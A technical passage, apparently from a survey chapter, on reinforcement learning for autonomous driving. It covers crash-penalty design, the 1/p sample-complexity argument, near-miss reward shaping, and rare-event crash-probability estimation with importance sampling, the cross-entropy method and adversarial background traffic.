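These goals produce different policies in the left-turn example, where the car turns if the gap is at least g seconds. Any threshold of 5 seconds or more minimises crash probability. Penalising crashes gives a threshold of 3 seconds if r is 98 and 5 seconds if r is 100. Completing as many turns as possible while limiting crashes to one in 600 episodes gives a threshold of 4 seconds, which is not the unique optimum under any penalty.

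*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) includes penalised and bounded training among its baselines. One network learns from a reward that combines speed with collision penalties. Another uses a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training until the policy meets a limit.

### The 1/p argument

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that penalising crashes can't make a car safe enough without making learning impractical. In their example, a policy learns to overtake. An episode with an accident returns −r, and every other episode returns between −1 and 1, high for smooth overtakes and low for staying behind the slower car.

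If an accident has probability p and penalty r, reckless overtaking can raise the expected return when pr is negligible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore conclude that keeping the accident probability to p requires r to be much larger than 1/p. More exactly, a policy that crashes with probability p or more has an expected return of at most 1 − p(1 + r), while a policy that never crashes has an expected return of at least −1, even if it never overtakes. The policy that never crashes is therefore at least as good once r reaches 2/p − 1.

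A penalty that large makes the return extremely noisy. Lemma 3 of the paper gives a lower bound on its variance:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

The bound follows from writing the variance as E[R²] − (E[R])². Crashes alone contribute pr² to E[R²], and the other episodes can't reduce that because squares are never negative. The mean E[R] lies between −pr − (1 − p) and −pr + (1 − p), so its square is at most (pr + 1 − p)². Subtracting that from pr² gives the bound, which is close to pr² when p is small and r is at least 1/p. Dividing all rewards by r would not help, because it would shrink the difference between a good overtake and a failed one by the same factor as the noise.

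If each episode has a small probability p of a crash, the learner needs 1/p episodes on average to encounter its first crash, and there is about a 37% chance that 1/p episodes contain no crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues infer that any algorithm for maximising the expected return needs at least 1/p episodes.

Their example is p = 10⁻⁹, or one accident in a billion episodes. Even if r is only 1/p, the return has a variance of about a billion and a standard deviation of about 32,000, although it stays between −1 and 1 in episodes without an accident. Estimating the expected return with a standard error of 0.1 would take 100 billion episodes. At 200 metres each, that is 20 billion km, more than twelve times the distance driven in Gigaflow's whole training run.

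The left-turn example has the same problem on a smaller scale. With g = 3 and r = 99, the car crashes in one episode in 300, and the crash term contributes 99²/300, or about 33, to the variance. The total variance is 33.25, and the mean is 0.5. Measuring that mean with a standard error of 0.05 takes 13,300 episodes. With g = 5, the mean is also 0.5 but there are no crashes, and 100 episodes are enough.

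Subtracting a baseline hardly reduces this noise. In the earlier gradient calculation, with a gap of 4 seconds, a penalty of 50 and a 50% chance of turning, the variance of the gradient estimate is 3.23. Subtracting the average return of 0.245 lowers it to 3.22. A baseline removes differences that were predictable before the car acted, but at that point there is no way to tell whether the other driver will accelerate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the baseline itself would be hard to estimate. They conclude that the safety rules should be hard constraints outside the learned part of the system.

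### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty r must far exceed 1/p only in the worst case. In the left-turn example with g = 3, 1/p is 300, but any penalty above 99 makes the crash-free threshold the best one. The required penalty depends on the risk of the individual decision, which is 1% for a gap between 3 and 5 seconds, and not on how often such gaps occur.

Suppose that in only one episode in ten million, the policy must choose between waiting and accepting a 1% risk of a crash. A policy that always accepted the risk would crash once in a billion episodes on average. A crash penalty of 100 would still make waiting the better choice, although the crash term would add only 0.00001 to the variance.

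The crash penalty r has to be very large when each manoeuvre carries only a tiny risk. Suppose every overtake has a two-in-a-billion chance of a crash, a completed overtake is worth 1 point more than staying behind, and the only way to lower the risk is to overtake less. Giving up an overtake then raises the expected return only if r is above about 500 million points.

Real driving presumably contains both concentrated and thinly spread risks. A moderate penalty can deal with the concentrated ones without much variance, but only if the learner detects them. In the example with rare gaps, a crash still occurs only about once in a billion episodes. The sampling problem is therefore harder to avoid than the variance problem.

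### Billions of simulated kilometres

Simulators have become much faster since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made their argument in 2016. Gigaflow's training run covered 1.6 billion km, which is 8 billion episodes of 200 metres. If the policy crashed once in a billion episodes throughout, the whole run would contain about eight crashes, too few to cover the many ways cars collide.

The same distance would contain about 1,900 crashes at the American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, and about 530 at the rate Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured in their own simulated world, one incident per 3 million km. Current simulators therefore cover enough distance to answer the 1/p argument reasonably well for a policy that crashes about as often as people do, but not for one whose crash probability is one in a billion.

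PPO also discards its episodes after each iteration, so it can use a crash only in the iteration where it occurs. An average Gigaflow iteration covers about 530,000 km. At one crash per billion episodes, only about one iteration in 375 would contain a crash. Even at one incident per 3 million km, most iterations would have none.

Actual training contains far more crashes, because the policy starts out untrained and the simulator fills the roads with reckless and inattentive drivers. This is a sensible way to avoid the 1/p limit, which applies to episodes drawn at their natural frequency. But the policy then trains in a more dangerous world than the one it is meant for, and the developer has to account for the difference.

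Wu and colleagues give another reason for optimism, describing self-play as an automatic curriculum in which the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy and produces harder interactions. This is true of Go, where a better opponent is harder to beat, but a better driver is often easier to share a road with because she avoids collisions too. The orderly driving that came to dominate Gigaflow's data suggests that self-play alone doesn't keep driving difficult.

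### Why the learning signal thins out

As a policy learns to avoid a dangerous action, it produces less evidence about that action. Suppose the gap is always 4 seconds and the crash penalty is 200. A turn then has an expected return of −1.01, so the car should wait. When the policy turns half the time, one episode in 200 contains a crash, and it takes about 800 episodes for the average gradient to be as large as its standard error. When the policy turns only 1% of the time, one episode in 10,000 contains a crash, and reaching the same ratio takes about 39,000 episodes.

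Most batches contain no crashes. Every turn in those batches earned a point, so the update makes turning more likely. The update from an occasional crash has to outweigh all of these small updates in the wrong direction.

Uneventful steps are nearly useless for learning because the critic usually predicts their returns accurately, which leaves gradients that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe as "vanishingly small". Filtering out these steps, as Gigaflow does, saves computation but doesn't add any crashes to the training data.

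The filter could remove some information about safety. If the largest advantages come from crashes, an action that changes the crash risk by less than about 1% falls below the filter's cut-off unless a crash follows. Still, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that filtering produced more robust policies, so any loss was apparently small compared with the benefit.

### Learning from danger before the crash

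The critic can also help the policy, because it can learn to assign low values to dangerous situations before a collision happens. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested theirs by placing a simulated car at every position on a stretch of road. The critic gave low values to cars that took a corner too fast. It also gave low values to a stationary car in front of a vehicle moving at 36 km/h and to a much faster car behind that vehicle.

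A policy with such a critic can learn from near misses as well as crashes. If it enters a corner too fast and gets through by luck, the predicted return still drops on the way in, which counts against the action that caused the drop. A crash at one junction can also lower the predicted value of similar situations at other junctions. The claim that a learner needs 1/p episodes is therefore too strong for crashes that resemble more common ones.

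The critic learns from crashes how much a crash lowers the return, and its predictions have errors. Suppose a crash loses 4 points. A 1% risk then lowers the expected return by 0.04, which a good critic might detect. A one-in-a-million risk lowers it by 0.000004, which is smaller than the error of almost any neural network. The published value maps show that the critic can identify obvious danger, but not whether it can tell a small risk from a tiny one.

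### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a developer can penalise them as well. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the two are closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds. *AgentDrive* (2026) classifies events using thresholds of 0.5 seconds for unsafe driving and 1 second for a near miss. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) includes a TTC penalty in the reward for vehicles at an intersection, alongside terms for collisions, progress, smoothness and reaching the destination. The developers set the weights through repeated training runs.

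TTC can give the learner feedback at every step in which two vehicles approach each other, but it assumes that both keep their current velocity. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that such measures depend mainly on their own assumptions and are not directly calibrated against observed collisions.

In the left-turn example, this assumption can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the reward penalises every turn that would cause a crash if the oncoming driver held her speed, which covers all turns into gaps under 3 seconds. The first policy has g = 3. The second can tell when the other driver is yielding, and it accepts any gap if she yields and otherwise waits for a gap of at least 5 seconds.

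| Policy | Turns attempted | Episodes with a near-miss penalty | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at gaps of 3 seconds or more | 83.3% | 0 | 1 in 300 |
| Turns if the driver yields, or at 5 seconds or more | 65% | 5% | 0 |

Training on near misses as a proxy for crash probability would discourage the safer behaviour. It would penalise the policy that never crashes for proceeding when other drivers yield, but not the policy that crashes, which records no near misses because all of its crashes involve drivers who accelerate.

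Tailgating produces a similar error. *AgentDrive* defines TTC only when the rear car is faster. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s with 6 metres between them therefore have no TTC, and a penalty based on it would be zero. If the front car brakes hard and the rear car brakes equally hard half a second later, the rear car needs 15 metres more road to stop, so it hits the front car.

*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses near misses to create training situations instead. It alternates between training the ego vehicle and training the cars around it on a straight highway in CARLA. The ego vehicle loses 40 points for a collision. The other cars earn rewards for coming close to it and getting in its way, but lose points for hard impacts. These rewards are meant to produce dangerous situations that the ego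 vehicle can escape, since a car boxed in on all sides learns little from crashing.

Grading crashes by impact also lets the other cars learn from differences in severity between collisions, which a yes-or-no indicator would ignore. Yang, Li and colleagues report that impacts stayed mild during this training. But impact and obstruction are part of both the reward and the evaluation, so good results on them show that the other cars learned to optimise the reward, not that fewer near misses would mean fewer crashes in ordinary traffic.

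Near-miss penalties are a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for behaviour that is supposed to help. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications and found shaping in 13, including rewards for keeping away from other vehicles. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping terms from the true objective. With shaping, the policy may give up something important to collect the extra reward.

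Some reward-shaping methods leave the best policy unchanged. One gives each state s a danger score D(s) and adds D(s) − γD(s′) to the reward when the car moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and D is zero once the episode ends. Over a whole episode, the discounted additions sum to D(s₀), whatever the car does. A car that has a near miss loses reward as it approaches the danger and regains it as it gets clear. This can speed up learning, but which policy is better still depends on the original reward, and therefore on rare crashes.

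### The car that never turns

Minimising p(θ) would not produce a useful driver, even if p(θ) could be calculated exactly. In the left-turn example, thresholds of 5 and 8 seconds both give a crash probability of zero, but the car turns in half of all episodes with the first and never turns with the second. If every turn had even a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, never turning would be the only optimum. Minimising crashes per kilometre doesn't solve this, because the rate is undefined for a parked car, which has no crashes and travels no distance.

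A crash penalty that is too large early in training can also teach the policy to stay parked. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, staying parked is worth 0, a crash is worth −99, and the untrained policy crashes on one trip in ten. Attempting a trip then has an expected return of −9, so the policy learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs. If the policy crashed on only one trip in a thousand, the expected return under the same penalty would be 0.9. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small crash penalty and gradually raising it to its true value.

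The published rewards they checked had the opposite problem and penalised crashes too little. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. For each reward, they also calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked had the same expected return. The lowest of these rates was about 2,000 times their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

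With 10-kilometre trips, a crash penalty of 99 makes driving worthwhile for any policy that crashes less than about once per 1,000 km. Raising that threshold to the human figure of one crash per 829,000 km would take a penalty of about 83,000. A trained policy may crash much less often than its reward permits.

The newer Tartu reward passes the first of these checks. At maximum weights, and ignoring the small terms, a car that crashes at 10 m/s halfway through an eight-waypoint route gets −1, while a parked car gets 0. But a completed route earns 2, so driving has the higher expected return as long as fewer than two-thirds of trips end in such a crash.

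Developers usually reward progress so that a policy cannot avoid crashes simply by staying parked. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* rewards each metre a vehicle advances along its route. The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues instead multiplies a driving-style score by three indicators, for no at-fault collision, no road departure and reaching the goal, so a car that doesn't reach the goal, including one that never moves, scores zero.

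This score is zero whether the car crashes or fails to arrive, so it can't distinguish the two. In the left-turn example, suppose completing the turn is the goal, every crash is the ego vehicle's fault, and driving style is perfect. The average score is then 50% with a threshold of 5 seconds, 83% with 3 seconds and 88% with 2 seconds, even though the car with the 2-second threshold crashes in 12% of its episodes.

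## Estimating a small crash probability

Once training stops, the policy no longer changes, so its crash probability under a stated distribution of episodes is fixed. A tester can estimate that probability without computing a gradient or deciding how to weigh crashes against completed turns. The training logs can't be used for the estimate, because the policy was changing while they were recorded. The tester therefore has to run new episodes, in which crashes are as rare as they were at the end of training.

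### A hundred crashes

The plain method is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running N independent episodes from the base distribution and dividing the number of crashes by N:

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(τᵢ),

where I is the collision indicator. Its variance is p(1 − p), so p̂ has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error ε, and solving for N gives the number of episodes:

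ε = √[(1 − p)/(Np)], N = (1 − p)/(pε²).

When p is small, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of crashes, Np. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes, however rare they are, and 5% requires about 400.

In the left-turn example with a threshold of 3 seconds, p is 1/300, and estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes 29,900 episodes. For a policy that crashes once per 829,000 km, the American rate for police-reported crashes, the same precision takes about 83 million km. At the speed and cost of the Gigaflow training run, simulating that distance would take half a day and cost around $400, so plain sampling is affordable. In a simulator ten thousand times slower, as rendered ones can be, the same test would take 14 years, and on a road it would have to run in real time.

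### How far a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied these statistics to test drives on public roads. It used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States as the benchmark and calculated the driving distance needed for each of three goals at 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
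|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the benchmark, with no events during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the benchmark to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% safer than the benchmark is safer, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The first goal gives the shortest possible test. If events occur at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when n is about 3/λ. For deaths, that is 275 million miles. The second goal requires about as many events as the hundred-crash rule. A 95% confidence interval of ±20% corresponds to a standard error of about 10%, which takes 96 deaths.

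For the third goal, the distance is

n = λ₁ [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²,

where λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ the car's rate, and the two numbers come from the normal distribution for 95% confidence and 80% power. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so small improvements are very hard to demonstrate. If the car were 5% safer instead of 20%, showing it for deaths would take 215 billion miles.

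A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances for deaths. These times depend heavily on fleet size. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Google's test fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver, enough to meet any of the goals for reported crashes but still short of the 275 million miles needed for the easiest goal for deaths.

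The calculation also assumes that the crash rate stays constant during the test, which suits a fixed policy in a fixed environment. But a company that updates its software and enters new cities accumulates miles from several policies under several distributions. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rates as known exactly, although the fatality rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Their estimate of the rate for all crashes, including unreported ones, is twice the reported rate. They conclude that test drives alone can't establish safety before release, and they list simulation and accelerated testing among the possible supplements.

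### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling draws episodes from a different distribution Q, in which crashes are more common, and corrects for the change. The derivation multiplies and divides each term of the crash probability by Q(τ):

p = Σ P(τ) I(τ) = Σ Q(τ) [P(τ)/Q(τ)] I(τ).

The last sum is an average over episodes drawn from Q, so a tester can estimate it by

p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(τᵢ) I(τᵢ), with w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ).

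An episode that is 50 times as likely under Q as under P gets a weight of 1/50. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average, as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every crash that can happen under P.

P(τ) and Q(τ) are both products of many factors. The factors for the policy's own actions are the same in both, so they cancel in the weight, leaving only the factors the tester changed, such as those for the starting positions or the behaviour of other drivers. The method therefore works even if the tester can't inspect the policy's internal calculations.

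In the left-turn example with g = 3, a crash requires a gap between 3 and 5 seconds (probability 1/3) and a driver who accelerates (1%). Suppose the simulator makes half of the drivers accelerate. Each crash then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one episode in six contains a crash. The average weight per episode, counting episodes without a crash as zero, is 0.02/6 = 1/300, as before.

Every crash has the same weight, so the relative error is that of a Monte Carlo estimate with p = 1/6. A relative error of 10% requires (1 − 1/6)/(1/6 × 0.01) = 500 episodes, compared with 29,900 for plain sampling. Importance sampling needs nearly as many crashes as plain sampling, about 83, but they occur much more often.

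The ideal Q would draw only episodes that end in a crash, in proportion to their probability under P. Every weight would then equal p, so a single episode would give p exactly. But constructing this distribution requires knowing p, so practical methods approximate it.

### The risk-based framework

O'Kelly and colleagues built a test of a complete driving system around this idea, partly in response to formal verification, which tries to prove that a system never violates a specification. Such a proof needs a definition of correct driving, and they doubt that anyone can write one. For example, if a truck is out of control behind the car, whether the car should run a red light to escape may depend on who is nearby. Their risk-based framework instead estimates the probability of a dangerous event in ordinary traffic, without assigning blame.

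Their test is a stretch of about 2 km on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the ego vehicle and five others. Each episode draws the following from the base distribution:

- each vehicle's starting position, within a 40-metre stretch of road and up to 25 cm either side of the lane's centre;
- its heading, up to 3.6 degrees off straight ahead;
- its starting speed, between 10 and 20 m/s;
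- 404 weights in the last layer of the neural network that drives the other vehicles.

The first three follow bell-shaped distributions with fixed limits. The 404 weights follow a joint normal distribution fitted to a set of networks trained to imitate recorded drivers.

O'Kelly and colleagues measure danger by the lowest time to collision (TTC) in an episode, and estimate the probability that it is at or below a threshold γ. To find a good sampling distribution Q, they use the cross-entropy method, which draws samples from the current Q in each round and uses them to update Q.

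1. The program draws 5,000 episodes from the current sampling distribution, which it can initialise at the base distribution, and records the lowest TTC in each.
2. It selects the most dangerous 1%. Once more than 1% of the episodes reach the target γ, it selects all of those instead.
3. It weights each selected episode by its probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the current one.
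4. It shifts the sampling distribution towards the weighted selection, by making those episodes more probable. A step size of 0.8 keeps part of the old distribution.
5. After 100 rounds, it takes the version whose worst 1% was the most dangerous, draws 100,000 new episodes from it, and computes the importance-sampling estimate.

The name comes from step 4, which approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal Q and the sampling distribution. Step 2 uses TTC instead of a crash indicator because crashes have a probability of about one in 80,000, so the first 5,000 episodes usually contain none. Those episodes can still be ranked by TTC to find the worst 1%.

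The learned distribution started the other vehicles in positions that boxed in the ego vehicle, made the vehicles behind it 20% faster, and led to more lane changes and hard braking. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per million episodes, with standard errors, for an ego vehicle that drives by lidar.

| Method | TTC ≤ 0.14 s | TTC ≤ 0.15 s | TTC ≤ 0.19 s | TTC ≤ 0.20 s |
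|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 1.3 million episodes | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 episodes | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Plain sampling, 100,000 episodes | 20 ± 14.1 | 100 ± 31.6 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |

For the same number of final episodes, importance sampling cut the standard error by more than a third at 0.14 seconds and by half at 0.15 seconds, but brought no improvement at 0.20 seconds. This comparison leaves out the 500,000 episodes used in the 100 learning rounds. If plain sampling had used all 600,000 episodes, its standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy estimate.

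The method did better on the main test, which used a policy that drives from camera images and takes about 15 times as long to simulate. Learning took 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes. With 50,000 further episodes, the estimate at the strictest threshold was 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 plain episodes. Running 70,000 plain episodes, to match the method's total, would still have left a standard error of about 39 per million.

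The cross-entropy estimates for this policy are below the plain ones at all four thresholds. The thresholds share the same episodes, so this agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The lidar policy's estimate at 0.19 seconds is also about 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from the long plain run. Low estimates are expected when a sampling distribution rarely produces some kinds of danger.

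O'Kelly and colleagues also use the weights to rank the dangerous episodes by how likely they are in ordinary traffic. Engineers can then fix common failures before rare ones, which a plain search for crashes doesn't allow.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Some failures have no useful near-miss score. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and fell once in about 110,000 episodes. When the only signal is whether the humanoid fell, the cross-entropy method can't pick out the worst 1% of episodes until falls become common. Testing with this method would have taken more episodes than the 300,000 used for training.

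Uesato and colleagues use failures from early in training, when the policy fails often, because they expect them to resemble later failures. Using episodes already collected during training, they train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To make predictions for the final policy, they set the stage input to the end of training. The predictor can be wrong about how often the final policy fails and still be useful, because it only has to identify which starting conditions are riskier than others.

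To find failures, the program draws many starting conditions, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy fails. In a driving task in the racing simulator TORCS, the starting condition was the track's shape and a failure was hitting a wall. The median number of episodes to the first failure on this task fell from 1,000 to 5. The median reduction was 198-fold across five agents, and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Finding a driving failure took 1.1 minutes, plus 5 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 2.7 hours.

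One failure shows that a policy is unsafe but not how unsafe. To estimate the probability, Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling over the starting conditions x, while the randomness during the episode stays beyond the tester's control. If f(x) is the probability of failure from x, the variance is lowest when

Q(x) ∝ P(x) √f(x).

To sample from this distribution, the program draws x from P and keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predictor in place of the unknown f.

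The number of episodes needed depends heavily on what the tester cannot control. In the left-turn example, if a tester can choose the gap but not the driver, the best Q draws only gaps between 3 and 5 seconds. Each crash has a weight of 1/3, but only 1% of episodes contain one, so a relative error of 10% takes 9,900 episodes. That is a third of the number needed with plain sampling, but 20 times the number needed when the tester could choose the driver.

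On the driving task, the predictor-based method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while plain sampling needed 11,000. On the humanoid task, the figures were 15,000 and 510,000. An estimate this loose can still be enough to choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, plain sampling had found no failures in 36 of them after 500,000 episodes, so it couldn't rank those 36. The predictor-based estimate led to a policy that failed less than a third as often.

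### Background vehicles that misbehave at chosen moments

In dense traffic, most crashes depend on what other drivers do during the episode. Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore train the background vehicles to create dangerous situations while tracking how unlikely their behaviour is (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

Most of the time, every vehicle follows a model of ordinary driving fitted to recorded data. Every tenth of a second, a formula estimates whether a crash is possible within about the next second. If so, it selects the most dangerous vehicle and manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. For each of these moments, the probability of the chosen action under the ordinary-driving model is divided by its probability under the network. The episode's weight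 is the product of these ratios, since the ratio is 1 at all other moments.

The network is trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is zero for an episode without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty for a crash with a larger weight. Training therefore raises the probability of crashes that would otherwise have large weights, which lowers the variance of the estimate.

If the network learned only from episodes it had generated itself, it could avoid this reward's largest penalties by never producing the crashes that incur them. Feng and colleagues observed that this made the estimate too low. They therefore collect the training episodes with a fixed rule that attempts the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, so those crashes keep appearing in the data whatever the network does.

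Feng and colleagues call their algorithm "dense" because it deletes every step at which no action could noticeably change the risk and connects the remaining steps as if they were consecutive. They prove that deleting steps whose actions make no difference leaves the average gradient unchanged and can't increase its variance. In a simpler task, in which the background vehicles only had to cause as many crashes as possible, the algorithm removed 99.3% of the steps. Without the deletions, training made no progress.

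In simulated ordinary traffic on a two-lane motorway, a driving model crashed 1.58 times per 10 million episodes of 400 metres, or once per 2.5 million km. Estimating this rate to the target precision, a 90% confidence interval of ±30%, requires 30 crashes and therefore 190 million episodes in ordinary traffic. With the trained background vehicles, the same precision took 91,000 episodes on average, about 2,100 times fewer.

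Crashes were about 20,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, but the number of episodes needed fell by a factor only a tenth as large because the crashes had uneven weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 episodes would have been enough. These figures exclude the episodes used to train the network, but the same background vehicles also worked with a second driving model without retraining.

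The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout, from 8.9 million tests to 3,760. On 25-km trips, the number fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. Feng and colleagues also drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks in Michigan, with virtual traffic added to its camera images. They reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for plain testing. They used simpler traffic models for these runs, because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The crash rates from the tracks therefore apply only to that simplified traffic.

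### Exploding weights

Importance sampling can also take more episodes than plain sampling. Suppose a driver brakes hard with probability 1% at each of 100 steps, and a tester raises this to 10% to provoke crashes. At a single step, the weight averages 1 and its square averages

0.01²/0.1 + 0.99²/0.9 = 1.09.

If the steps are independent, the square of the episode's weight averages 1.09¹⁰⁰, or about 5,500. If crashes are unrelated to hard braking, the tester needs about 5,500 times as many episodes as with plain sampling.

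About 37% of ordinary episodes contain no hard braking, but the tester's distribution produces such an episode only once in 38,000, so each one carries a weight of nearly 13,800. The estimate is usually far too low until one of these episodes ends in a crash, and then it jumps.

If the tester raises the probability at only three steps, the average square is 1.09³, or about 1.3, so the worst case needs only 30% more episodes. Feng and colleagues rely on this when they leave 99.8% of the steps unchanged. O'Kelly and colleagues instead limit the increase by letting the mean of each of the 404 network weights move by at most 0.01. This keeps the calculation stable and the drivers plausible, but restricts the dangers the search can emphasise.

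Yang and colleagues reduce the variance after the tests, with a technique called control variates. They sample from a mixture of several distributions, calculate quantities whose true averages are known, and use regression to remove the part of the results explained by chance deviations from those averages. The regression adapts to the car under test, which helps when the sampling distribution was designed for a different car. If applied at every step, the technique would need one coefficient for each possible sequence of distributions, or more than 10³⁰ for two distributions over 100 steps. Applying it only at three critical moments reduces this to eight. They report a further reduction of about 30 times, but in a single overtaking manoeuvre whose starting gap varied by only 2 metres.

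### Crashes that the sampling distribution misses

A sampling distribution that works well for one policy can fail for another. Suppose a developer retrains the left-turn policy so that it now accepts gaps of 2.5 seconds. Drivers who hold their speed can then cause crashes, and the true crash probability is 6.2%. With half of the drivers accelerating, reaching a relative error of 10% takes 2,900 episodes, almost twice as many as with plain sampling. If the tester had made every driver accelerate, which was even more efficient for the old policy, the estimate would settle at 0.42%, and running more episodes would not correct it.

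Giving every crash some probability removes the bias but may not help in practice. Suppose the driving model that Feng and colleagues tested had another fault, which caused one crash per 10 million episodes at moments their formula classified as harmless. These crashes would keep their natural frequency and a weight of 1. In 91,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that none would occur, and the estimate would then be about 40% too low, with a misleadingly small standard error. If one did occur, the estimate would be about 40 times the true value. These rare overestimates would make the average correct over many repetitions of the 91,000 tests.

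Feng and colleagues could check for such faults because they had also run 234 million plain episodes in the simulator. Importance sampling and plain testing agreed on the overall crash rate, and on the rates for different types of crash, within the precision of the tests. A tester who uses importance sampling because plain testing requires too many episodes can't make that comparison.

Uesato and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because a final policy may fail in ways its earlier versions did not. They suggest running plain sampling alongside and using its estimate if it finds at least several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against faults common enough for plain sampling to find.

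### A precise estimate for the wrong traffic

All these methods estimate the crash probability under the base distribution P, and none can correct errors in P. In the left-turn example with g = 3, the crash probability is a third of the proportion of drivers who accelerate. If P puts that proportion at 1% but it is really 2%, the true crash probability is 1 in 150. The 500 episodes will still give an estimate of about 1 in 300, with a standard error of 10%.

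The tester can see how the estimate depends on the assumed proportion of drivers who accelerate without rerunning any simulations. Changing the weight of each crash from 0.02 to 0.04 gives the estimate for a proportion of 2%. But measuring the true proportion to within 10% means observing about 9,900 drivers at such junctions, enough to include about 100 who accelerate. Importance sampling removes the need to wait for 100 crashes, but it still requires data on the rare behaviour that leads to them.

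This is harder for a whole traffic model. In the framework of O'Kelly and colleagues, the frequency of very reckless driving depends on the tails of a normal distribution fitted to a limited set of networks, and highway recordings contain few examples of such driving to check that frequency against. They argue that the search still finds dangerous scenarios when the base distribution is wrong. However, the ranking of those scenarios by likelihood is then unreliable too.

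## When training episodes differ from the road

Training episodes can differ from real driving by design or because the simulator is inaccurate. Developers add reckless drivers and slippery roads because a policy learns little from uneventful trips. They usually know what they changed and can sometimes correct for it, but nobody knows the size of a simulator's errors, so those errors carry over into the trained policy.

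### Practising hard cases more often

Write P for the distribution of episodes on the road and Q for the distribution in training. If a developer draws hard scenarios more often and changes nothing else, training maximises

J_Q(θ) = E_Q[R(τ)],

the average return over the training mix. Multiplying each return by w(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ), the weight used in importance sampling, restores the original objective, because E_Q[w(τ)R(τ)] = E_P[R(τ)]. In the gradient formula, each episode's contribution gets the same factor.

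Whether leaving out the weights changes the best policy depends largely on what the policy can observe. In the left-turn example, the ego vehicle observes the gap but not the other driver's intention. With a crash penalty of 50, the best policy accepts every gap of 3 seconds or more. If the simulator draws gaps between 3 and 5 seconds twice as often, the best decision at each gap stays the same, and the policy trains more on those gaps.

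Suppose instead that 10% of drivers accelerate in the simulator, but only 1% do on the road. In the simulator, turning into a 4-second gap then has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, but the true value is 0.49. Training settles on a threshold of 5 seconds, so on the road the car turns in 50% of episodes when it should turn in 83%.

The weights correct this. Drivers who accelerate get a weight of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and all others get 0.99/0.9 = 1.1, so turning is worth 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.49 again. For a policy that turns half the time, the weights and the new sampling together also reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to 0.43, from 3.23 when episodes are sampled at road frequencies, because crashes occur ten times as often and each counts a tenth as much.

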